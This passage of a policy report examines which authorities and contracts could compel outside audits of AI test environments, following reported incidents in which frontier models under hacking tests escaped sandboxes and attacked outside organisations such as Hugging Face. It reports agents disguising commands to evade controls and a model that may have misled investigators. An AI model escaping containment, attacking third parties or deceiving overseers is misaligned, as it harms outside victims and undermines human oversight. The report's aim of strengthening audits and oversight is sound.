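The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Its members are AI companies, which may prefer to keep such work in-house, but the investigation at OpenAI supports the claim. Three people spent six days on about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 70 per person per day, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

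Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. A team auditing an entire AI company would therefore be very large. An environment audit needs fewer kinds of expert. Ordinary security testers already know how to look for open connections, shared logins and forgotten keys, and many companies employ them. AI specialists would be needed mainly for the harness, the task and the escape trial. The shortage of auditors is therefore probably less severe for environment audits than for model audits, although testers would still need training in how agents behave.

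Random assignment would make any shortage worse. Suppose six organisations could audit a laboratory's environment, but two sell it other services, one helped design its sandbox and one is busy. That leaves two, and the laboratory could easily guess which one it would get. A national pool would need to be much larger before random assignment made much difference.

Some of the support for outside audits also comes from people who might carry them out. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the heads of several evaluation organisations signed the September letter. They would benefit from more work for evaluators, and perhaps have less interest in strict checks on evaluators themselves. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, and they know better than most how companies restrict access.

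### Who audits the evaluators?

Evaluators run dangerous tests too, as the incidents at Irregular and AISI showed. METR (2026) reported in *Update on Security at METR* that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller account. The scan was a first-party check, like the first search at Anthropic, which missed the January break-in. UK AISI has also been reviewing its own past evaluations for similar behaviour.

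METR also disclosed two attacks on its systems by outsiders. In March, someone stole an access key for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR and its security consultants believe neither attack reached sensitive information. METR regarded both as near misses and increased its spending on security. Such attacks would matter more if METR held lists of unfixed faults in other organisations' sandboxes.

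Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could check audits of test environments with repeat measurements, as in Gujarat, by picking a few recently approved environments at random, running the probes again, and comparing the results with the auditor's report. The body would need only a small staff, but it would have to have the right to access the operators' systems.

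## Who can compel an audit under present law?

No authority in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom appears to have clear power to require an independent audit of a company's test environment before a run. Laws written for AI mostly apply once a company releases a model. Older laws on consumer protection, nuisance and negligence cover testing too, but usually only after a test has harmed someone.

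To order such an audit, an authority would need a legal power that covers unreleased models and lets it send in an outside auditor. To make the audit effective, it would also need to be able to stop a run or impose a penalty large enough to change the developer's behavior.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attackers. The article doesn't require an outsider to do or check any of this.

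#### The exemption for testing

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. According to the explanatory recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law should not undermine research and development. A hacking test of an unreleased model fits this exemption closely.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that gets out of its test environment by accident and attacks a real company is not taking part in such a trial, even though it is acting in the real world.

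Internal use is a better argument for applying the Act. A company can put a model into service without selling it, for example by using it to write the company's own software. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. A laboratory whose engineers already rely on a powerful unreleased model may therefore have to meet all the Act's duties for it. Tests run before any such use are arguably still exempt, even though nobody yet knows what the model can do at that stage.

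Once a model is on the market, the Commission can probably also ask how the company tested it earlier, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. However, the dangerous runs may have ended long before the Commission can ask about them.

#### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or if it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and a provider that refuses them access risks a fine.

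The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted the day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, allows access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Experts may get the same levels of access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the experts do.

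The regulation also requires the Commission to assess an expert's independence before appointment, considering any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Irregular's contracts with laboratories would count against its appointment. The company under examination can object to an expert but doesn't choose one, which removes much of the pressure that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient.

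These are the strongest access powers any of the three governments has over AI companies, but they are powers to evaluate a model. The infrastructure that hosts a model is usually separate from the sandbox where the model runs commands, and the sandbox may belong to a supplier. The Commission could argue that it needs to see the sandbox to judge whether the provider's safety testing is adequate. This would be harder to argue for a model that is not yet on the market.

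The Commission's power to order a halt also concerns the market. It can restrict or recall a model, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it has initial evidence of an infringement. The regulation mentions a market ban only as an example of an urgent measure, so it does not rule out an order to halt a test. But if the exemption covers the test, there is no infringement to base the order on.

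The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

#### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

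Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The evaluators examine the model, but nobody has to check the environment they test it in.

The Code also provides for outside security reviews in some circumstances, and it mentions sandboxes as a protection against a model copying itself out. Its main security goal is to prevent theft of the model's weights. Such a reviewer could reasonably examine a test sandbox, but might not check whether a model could attack outsiders from it.

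#### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, changed little about who can compel an audit. Its best-known effect was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from those for general-purpose models, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. One regulator can therefore examine both a company's chatbot and the model behind it, but the amended Act keeps the exemption for testing before release.

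### Federal powers in the United States

#### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a government review of models with advanced cyber skills. Participating developers give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to selected partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The companies reportedly persuaded the White House not to interfere with some of their testing during development.

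The government can still press companies to accept audits, because it buys AI services, funds research and controls exports. A company that wants federal contracts may feel unable to decline an audit. An agency could in principle make a sandbox audit a condition of a contract, though nothing suggests that any has.

The review would be a poor substitute for an audit. It measures what a model can do, and a model may already have spent months in the developer's own test environments by the time agencies see it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors of the government's evaluation standards, but they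 would not assess the test environments.

#### CAISI

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has no power to inspect a company that declines, halt a run or impose a fine.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires an independent evaluation of every federal agency's information security each year, including tests of a representative sample of its systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, so its own test environments could be in that sample. This may be the nearest thing in present law to a compulsory outside audit of an AI test environment. But it happens only once a year, and the evaluators mainly check whether the agency's information is safe from intruders. They might never check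 whether a program inside the environment could attack somebody else.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban doesn't mention AI, and it applies whether or not a product has been released. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

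A subpoena can compel a company to produce documents and testimony, but not to admit an auditor. The FTC usually gets outside assessments through settlements. In 2011 Google agreed to independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years, after a complaint about its social network Buzz. In 2025 the web host GoDaddy agreed to hire an independent assessor to review its security every two years, after the FTC accused it of failing to protect its customers' websites. The GoDaddy order is the more useful precedent because it concerns how a company runs its computers.

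An order for an AI laboratory could follow the same pattern and require an audit of each new class of test environment. The order would have to be specific, because in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, for requiring "reasonable" security without stating what that meant. A list of concrete checks, such as probing outbound access from every machine the model could take over, would be easier to defend than an order to "contain models adequately".

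Assessments ordered by the FTC can also be weak. Facebook had been under a similar order since 2012. Its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied these reports, found in 2018 that assessors often relied on what company managers told them. Facebook also chose and paid its assessor, as polluters did in Gujarat.

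The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under the general ban. If the company then breaks its settlement, it faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. These can add up to large sums, such as the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay in 2019. The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction, which could in theory stop a testing programme, but a court is unlikely to act within the 30 hours a run takes.

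To use any of these powers, the FTC has to show deception or unfairness. Deception is easier to show if a company has publicly described its sandboxes as secure. Unfairness requires substantial harm to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Harm to people whose data a model read could qualify, but an open connection that no model has yet used would make a weak case.

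### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of the largest models, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using models internally, so the law reaches unreleased models.

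SB 53 doesn't require an audit. The framework it requires has to explain how the company uses third parties to assess risks, and a company could apparently comply by explaining that it rarely does. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before passing the bill. A previous California bill, SB 1047, would have required such audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

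Neither draft would have guaranteed a check of test environments, because both audits concerned whether a company was following its own safety rules.

A company's duty to follow its own framework could make an audit compulsory. If the framework said that an outsider would audit every new class of test environment, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each missed audit. That legal risk may discourage companies from making such promises.

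The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow as well. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands, so lawyers could argue over whether this category applies.

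Legislators dropped a requirement for annual independent audits from an early draft of New York's RAISE Act before passing the bill in June 2025. The Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's approach but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

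Neither state can use these laws to order a company to stop a test. The penalties are also small for the largest developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue at which SB 53's extra duties begin.

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general can investigate without an AI law. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Iowa joined a coalition that called OpenAI's failure to ensure its products' safety an imminent risk to the members' states, according to the Iowa Attorney General. California served its own subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

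The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded to a subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If California's account is right, a subpoena can be a slow way to learn even about past incidents.

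#### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state has its own frontier AI law, but the title page of the complaint cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, which are much older. Both apply to a company's conduct whether or not it has released the model.

In its unfair competition claim, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". No earlier case brought by a public authority seems to have depended so directly on the quality of an AI sandbox.

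California's nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing endangers the public at large, as a leaking chemical plant would. OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed a handful of identifiable organisations, which can sue for themselves. California anticipates this in its complaint, arguing that almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

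California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted once, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. But in a California case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, judges counted individual communications as violations, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million.

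A judge who found OpenAI liable could issue an injunction ordering it to submit its test environments to an independent monitor and forbidding certain tests until the monitor approved them. California's public requests don't specify an auditor, and the court may never get as far as an injunction. But a settlement could require an auditor, as many FTC settlements have, and it could come years before a judgment.

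Four non-profit groups filed a broader suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a court to restrain all five companies under the same law. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property. California's courts accept, within limits, that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to fight a practice.

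#### Consent as leverage

An attorney general can also extract promises from a company that needs the state's agreement. In October 2025, OpenAI needed California's agreement to restructure its business. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that the office secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". The office could have sought a requirement for outside audits in the same negotiation. But such chances are rare, and this one came before anyone knew that test environments were a problem.

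### The United Kingdom

AISI has tested more frontier models than most governments' institutes, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. It can also lose access for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access after 17 days. Because AISI can't insist on seeing a model, it can't insist on inspecting the sandbox either.

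The government has more power over AISI's own environments. AISI is part of the science department, so a minister could instruct it to have an outsider audit every new cyber range. This would need no legislation and would cover one of the three operators whose tests went wrong, but it would not cover the companies.

#### Data protection regulators

Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the UK's Information Commissioner can compel an audit by ordering an organisation to let inspectors examine its premises, equipment and handling of personal data. EU data protection authorities have similar powers and can also ban an organisation from processing data. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. These rules still apply to testing that the AI Act exempts.

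A well-designed hacking test contains data only about invented people, so before the run a data protection regulator would usually have no personal data to protect and no reason to inspect the sandbox. Data protection law might begin to matter when a model gets out and reads a real database, as Anthropic's models did. The regulator could then ask what had allowed it, and might examine the sandbox in detail.

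### Liability for harm done by a test

A company may also choose to be audited because it fears having to pay for an accident. Courts have not settled how the law applies to attacks by models under test, and computer-misuse law, the obvious candidate, fits rather badly.

#### Computer-misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The UK's Computer Misuse Act likewise requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. A model is not a person in law, and its operators usually didn't intend it to attack anyone real. According to KQED, OpenAI's models were told to hack but were not told to leave the test environment.

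Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who learned that a model was attacking outsiders and let it continue. OpenAI's decision on June 27 does not fully fit that description, because the agents had broken into OpenAI's own package store.

Victims can sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. But the Act doesn't allow suits over negligently designed software, and a company would probably describe a faulty sandbox that way.

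#### Negligence

To succeed in a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss the law compensates. The victim doesn't have to prove intent.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. An operator is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss *L*:

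B < P × L

Suppose an audit costs $100,000, including the delay, and would cut the chance of a $20 million accident from 2% to 1%. The relevant *P* is that one-point reduction, so the audit is worth $200,000 and a careful operator would pay for it. If the audit cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $20,000 and the operator could reasonably decline. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they show why evidence about what audits catch would matter in court.

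A laboratory would not have a complete defence just because other laboratories don't commission audits either. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs had them at the time. The court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt an available precaution. For the same reason, AISI's remark that open internet access was common practice in frontier testing would be a weak defence.

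Before July, an operator could say with some justification that nobody expected a model to break out of a package store and attack another company. The summer's incidents make future claims easier because operators can no longer say this.

#### Why the pressure is weak

A serious obstacle is that courts in California and England often refuse compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, unless the two sides had a special relationship. A company that spends a month rebuilding its servers may have suffered only financial loss. The outcome may depend on whether a court treats altered files as damaged property.

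Victims also have to know who attacked them. The law firm Lowenstein observes that the party that caused such an incident may hold the main record of it and may not check that record until something else prompts a review. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but a small business might never find out that a model had read its customer database.

An audit report could also hurt the company that paid for it. If the report lists an open connection, and the company starts the run anyway and a model uses the connection to harm someone, the victim's lawyers will ask for the report. A cautious company might prefer not to know about such problems, but a court can hold it responsible for a danger it should have discovered. The company could instead have its lawyers commission the audit and claim that the report is confidential legal advice, which would protect the company but prevent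 outsiders from reading the report.

### The authorities compared

The table shows the law as of early December 2026. It leaves out bills that have not passed and powers that a laboratory or supplier might give an auditor by contract.

| Authority | Does its power reach tests before release? | Can it require an outside auditor? | Can it stop a run? | Maximum or likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
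| European Commission, under the AI Act | Mostly not, because of the exemption; perhaps for models already in internal use | It can appoint experts to evaluate a model, but not clearly a test environment | Not clearly; it can keep a model off the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, under SB 53 | Partly, through reports on internal use | No, unless the company's own framework promises one | No | $1 million per violation |
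| New York, under the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Partly, as in California | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House, under Executive Order 14409 | Yes, but only for companies that take part | No | No | None directly; possible loss of federal business |
| CAISI | Yes, by agreement | No | No | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if there is deception or unfairness | Yes, usually through a settlement | Only through a court | Usually none at first; over $50,000 per violation of an order |
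| California's attorney general, under unfair competition and nuisance law | Yes | Only if a court orders it or the company settles | Only through a court | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution and possible loss of profits |
| AISI | Yes, by agreement | No | Only its own runs | None |
| UK and EU data protection regulators | Only where the test involves personal data | They can carry out audits themselves | They can restrict the use of personal data | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or a fixed sum if higher |
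| Civil courts, in negligence claims | Yes, normally after harm | Rarely | Possibly, by injunction | Compensation for the victim's losses |

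## How could new laws or contracts make audits compulsory?

Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would introduce outside checks of some kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their shared design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up evaluations of advanced AI and the government can block dangerous models. The bills mainly concern models and companies' safety rules, so whether they led to audits of test environments would depend on how the regulator used its powers.

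Some sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have the summer's incidents in mind. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic co-sponsor, complains that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### The bills in Congress

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), so it would cover a company long before the model's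 release.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the two kinds of outsider used in the July version. A licensed verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and a third-party auditor would certify that the developer was following it. If the framework didn't mention test networks, the auditor would have no commitment about them to check. The verification organisation could refuse to call a framework adequate unless it provided for outside checks of test environments, but a company that could choose its verifier might look for a less demanding one.

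*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* says the Commerce Secretary could also have suspended or restricted a model, even one used only inside the company. Policy Gradients adds that the department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An open connection that no model had yet used would be very unlikely to qualify.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill still relies on verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so they would probably still mainly check the company's own framework.

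#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reports. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking.

Approval for release comes after most of the dangerous testing. Refusing it would protect the public from the finished model, but would not help a company that the model had attacked during a test. A regulator could address this by accepting test results only from environments that had already been audited. Developers would then have to arrange the audit before the first run, because a later audit would not make the results acceptable.

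#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Of the three bills, it would intervene earliest. However, the evaluators' tests would also need an environment, and the developer could still run its first hacking tests before the rule applied.

The draft would also let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could perhaps use this power to demand live monitoring of tests, although Hashim and colleagues discuss it mainly as a way to restrict automated AI research.

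The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and this rule could matter more for test environments than the draft's evaluators would. If it covers models under test, Anthropic might have to pay for damage that Mythos 5 did in an environment AISI built, even though AISI had opened the internet connection. This seems harsh on the developer, but it would give every laboratory a strong reason to inspect a tester's environment, or have someone else inspect it, before handing over a model.

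The bill would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost as soon as it was signed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, those measures would not apply until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

An emergency power also depends on someone telling the Secretary about the emergency. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after Hugging Face had stopped it. A separate bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would have the same problem. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

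### Proposals outside Congress

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The evaluators could inspect test environments if their terms allowed it. The power to block training would not obviously cover tests, even where the two share infrastructure, as they did at OpenAI. The 60-day wait might reduce the pressure to start testing at once, so a laboratory could fit in a proper audit first.

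The Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could cover test environments. But an agreement between governments normally binds a country's companies only once that country has written it into law, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that the principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

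| Proposal | Would it reach a test environment before a run? | Who would check? | Who could halt testing? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Only if the company's safety framework covered it | Licensed private organisations | Commerce Secretary, if a model was dangerous enough | Not before Commerce had licensed the organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Indirectly, if approval for release depended on audited tests | Private organisations | The regulator could refuse release, which isn't the same as halting a test | Not before the approval system was running |
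| SAFE AI Act draft | Possibly, through evaluators and oversight rules | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Halting power almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Amodei's outline | Possibly, through evaluators inside laboratories | Outside evaluators | Government, for risky training | No date; it would need legislation |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Undecided | Each government under its own law | Negotiations in 2027 |

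The White House may act sooner than any of them. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Those auditors may not examine test environments, and the White House can't enforce the instruction by withholding a permit, because the June executive order didn't create one. Companies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the government. If so, the quickest way to get test environments audited would be to include them in these auditors' terms of engagement.

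### Objections to the proposals

#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Audits have a fixed cost, which burdens small organisations most. A $100,000 audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year, but 5% for a testing firm that earned $2 million. A threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act would exempt small developers, but not a small firm that tests large developers' models. A law or contract could make the large developers pay for those audits, since they need the tests and choose who runs them.

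Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and nothing published suggests it caused damage on that scale.

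Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Laboratories could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators paid this way would still depend on repeat business, like Gujarat's pollution auditors.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill put business interests ahead of safety and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" but agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates objected, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode is a reason to be suspicious of any clause that lets laboratories choose their auditors, but a poor reason to reject audits,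 since the critics wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did.

One remedy is to take control of evaluators' funding away from the laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now depend on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

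#### Missing methods and a political regulator

Congress could also require audits before anyone knows how to do them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework for relying on third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations whose methods don't yet exist. The objection is weaker for test environments, because a law could start with simple checks, such as outbound probes and an alarm drill, and add escape trials later.

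The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data developers would have to share under an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. An environment audit needs less sensitive data than a model audit.

Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department also risks political interference. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the department's AI centre, which it calls CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House could press the centre to pass a doubtful environment to get a model released quickly, or to fail one belonging to a company it disliked. Publishing the pass conditions in advance would make either harder to hide.

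States such as California could require environment audits even if Congress did not, because none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. LawAI opposed the earlier draft partly because it would have overridden too much state law.

### Compulsion by contract

Private companies can make audits compulsory for one another without waiting for Congress. Card companies, for example, require banks to make shops comply with the industry's security standard, PCI DSS. A shop that doesn't comply can be charged fees by its bank and eventually lose the ability to take cards.

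#### Laboratories and testers

A laboratory has similar power over its testing firms because they need its model. Its contract could require an independent audit of each class of environment, and the laboratory could set its computers to block requests from any environment without a current pass. With these controls, the firm in the Tellmarsh example could not have started its 400 runs while the package mirror still reached the internet.

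A laboratory can enforce an audit requirement better by refusing access to its model than by threatening to punish a breach, because refusing access prevents the run. But this works only while the laboratory controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it in a badly built environment without asking permission.

An evaluator invited to use a laboratory's own environment could also refuse to start until an outsider had checked it. Evaluators could add this condition to the standard terms that some already use. They have limited bargaining power because they want access to unreleased models and a laboratory might find someone less demanding. They would have more if they insisted on the condition together, although competition law might limit how far commercial evaluators could coordinate.

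Contracts are least useful when a laboratory tests its own model on its own machines. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from such an environment, so no supplier's contract could have prevented the attack. An insurer, a customer or the company that hosts the servers would have to press the laboratory for an audit.

#### Insurers and customers

Insurers have compelled inspections before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and sent engineers to inspect them, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover AI tests run with misuse filters off unless an auditor had approved the test environment.

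An insurer may try to cancel a policy if the customer gave it false answers. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, alleging that the manufacturer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A testing firm that falsely reported an audit could lose its cover in the same way, but the people its model had harmed might then be less likely to receive compensation.

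AI testing is harder to insure than boilers. Insurers have only a few known incidents from which to set prices, and one fault at a shared supplier could lead to claims from several laboratories at once, so insurers may prefer to exclude the risk. The largest laboratories could also do without insurance, so insurers would probably not have much power over them unless a law required cover.

Most customers have little reason to ask about test environments, because they buy the finished model and are unlikely to be attacked by accident during testing. Cloud companies have more reason to ask, because an attack launched from their machines can harm their other customers.

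#### What a breach of contract can remedy

If the testing firm skipped the audit and the model broke into the real removals company called Tellmarsh, the laboratory could end the contract and claim its own losses, such as the cost of an investigation. If the contract included an indemnity, the firm would also have to cover claims that others brought against the laboratory.

The removals company signed nothing, so it normally couldn't sue for breach of contract. But in English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets two companies give an outsider the right to enforce a term, even if they identify the outsider only as a member of a class. A laboratory and its tester could therefore promise compensation to "anyone whose computer system the model enters without permission". American courts also let intended beneficiaries enforce a contract. Companies usually write contracts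 to exclude such claims, and few would make this promise without pressure from a regulator.

The contract should also require the testing firm to carry insurance, in case it can't afford the compensation it promised, and to tell victims what happened. Even then, compensation can't undo the harm to a stranger whose private records have been read.

### How the United States licenses work on dangerous pathogens

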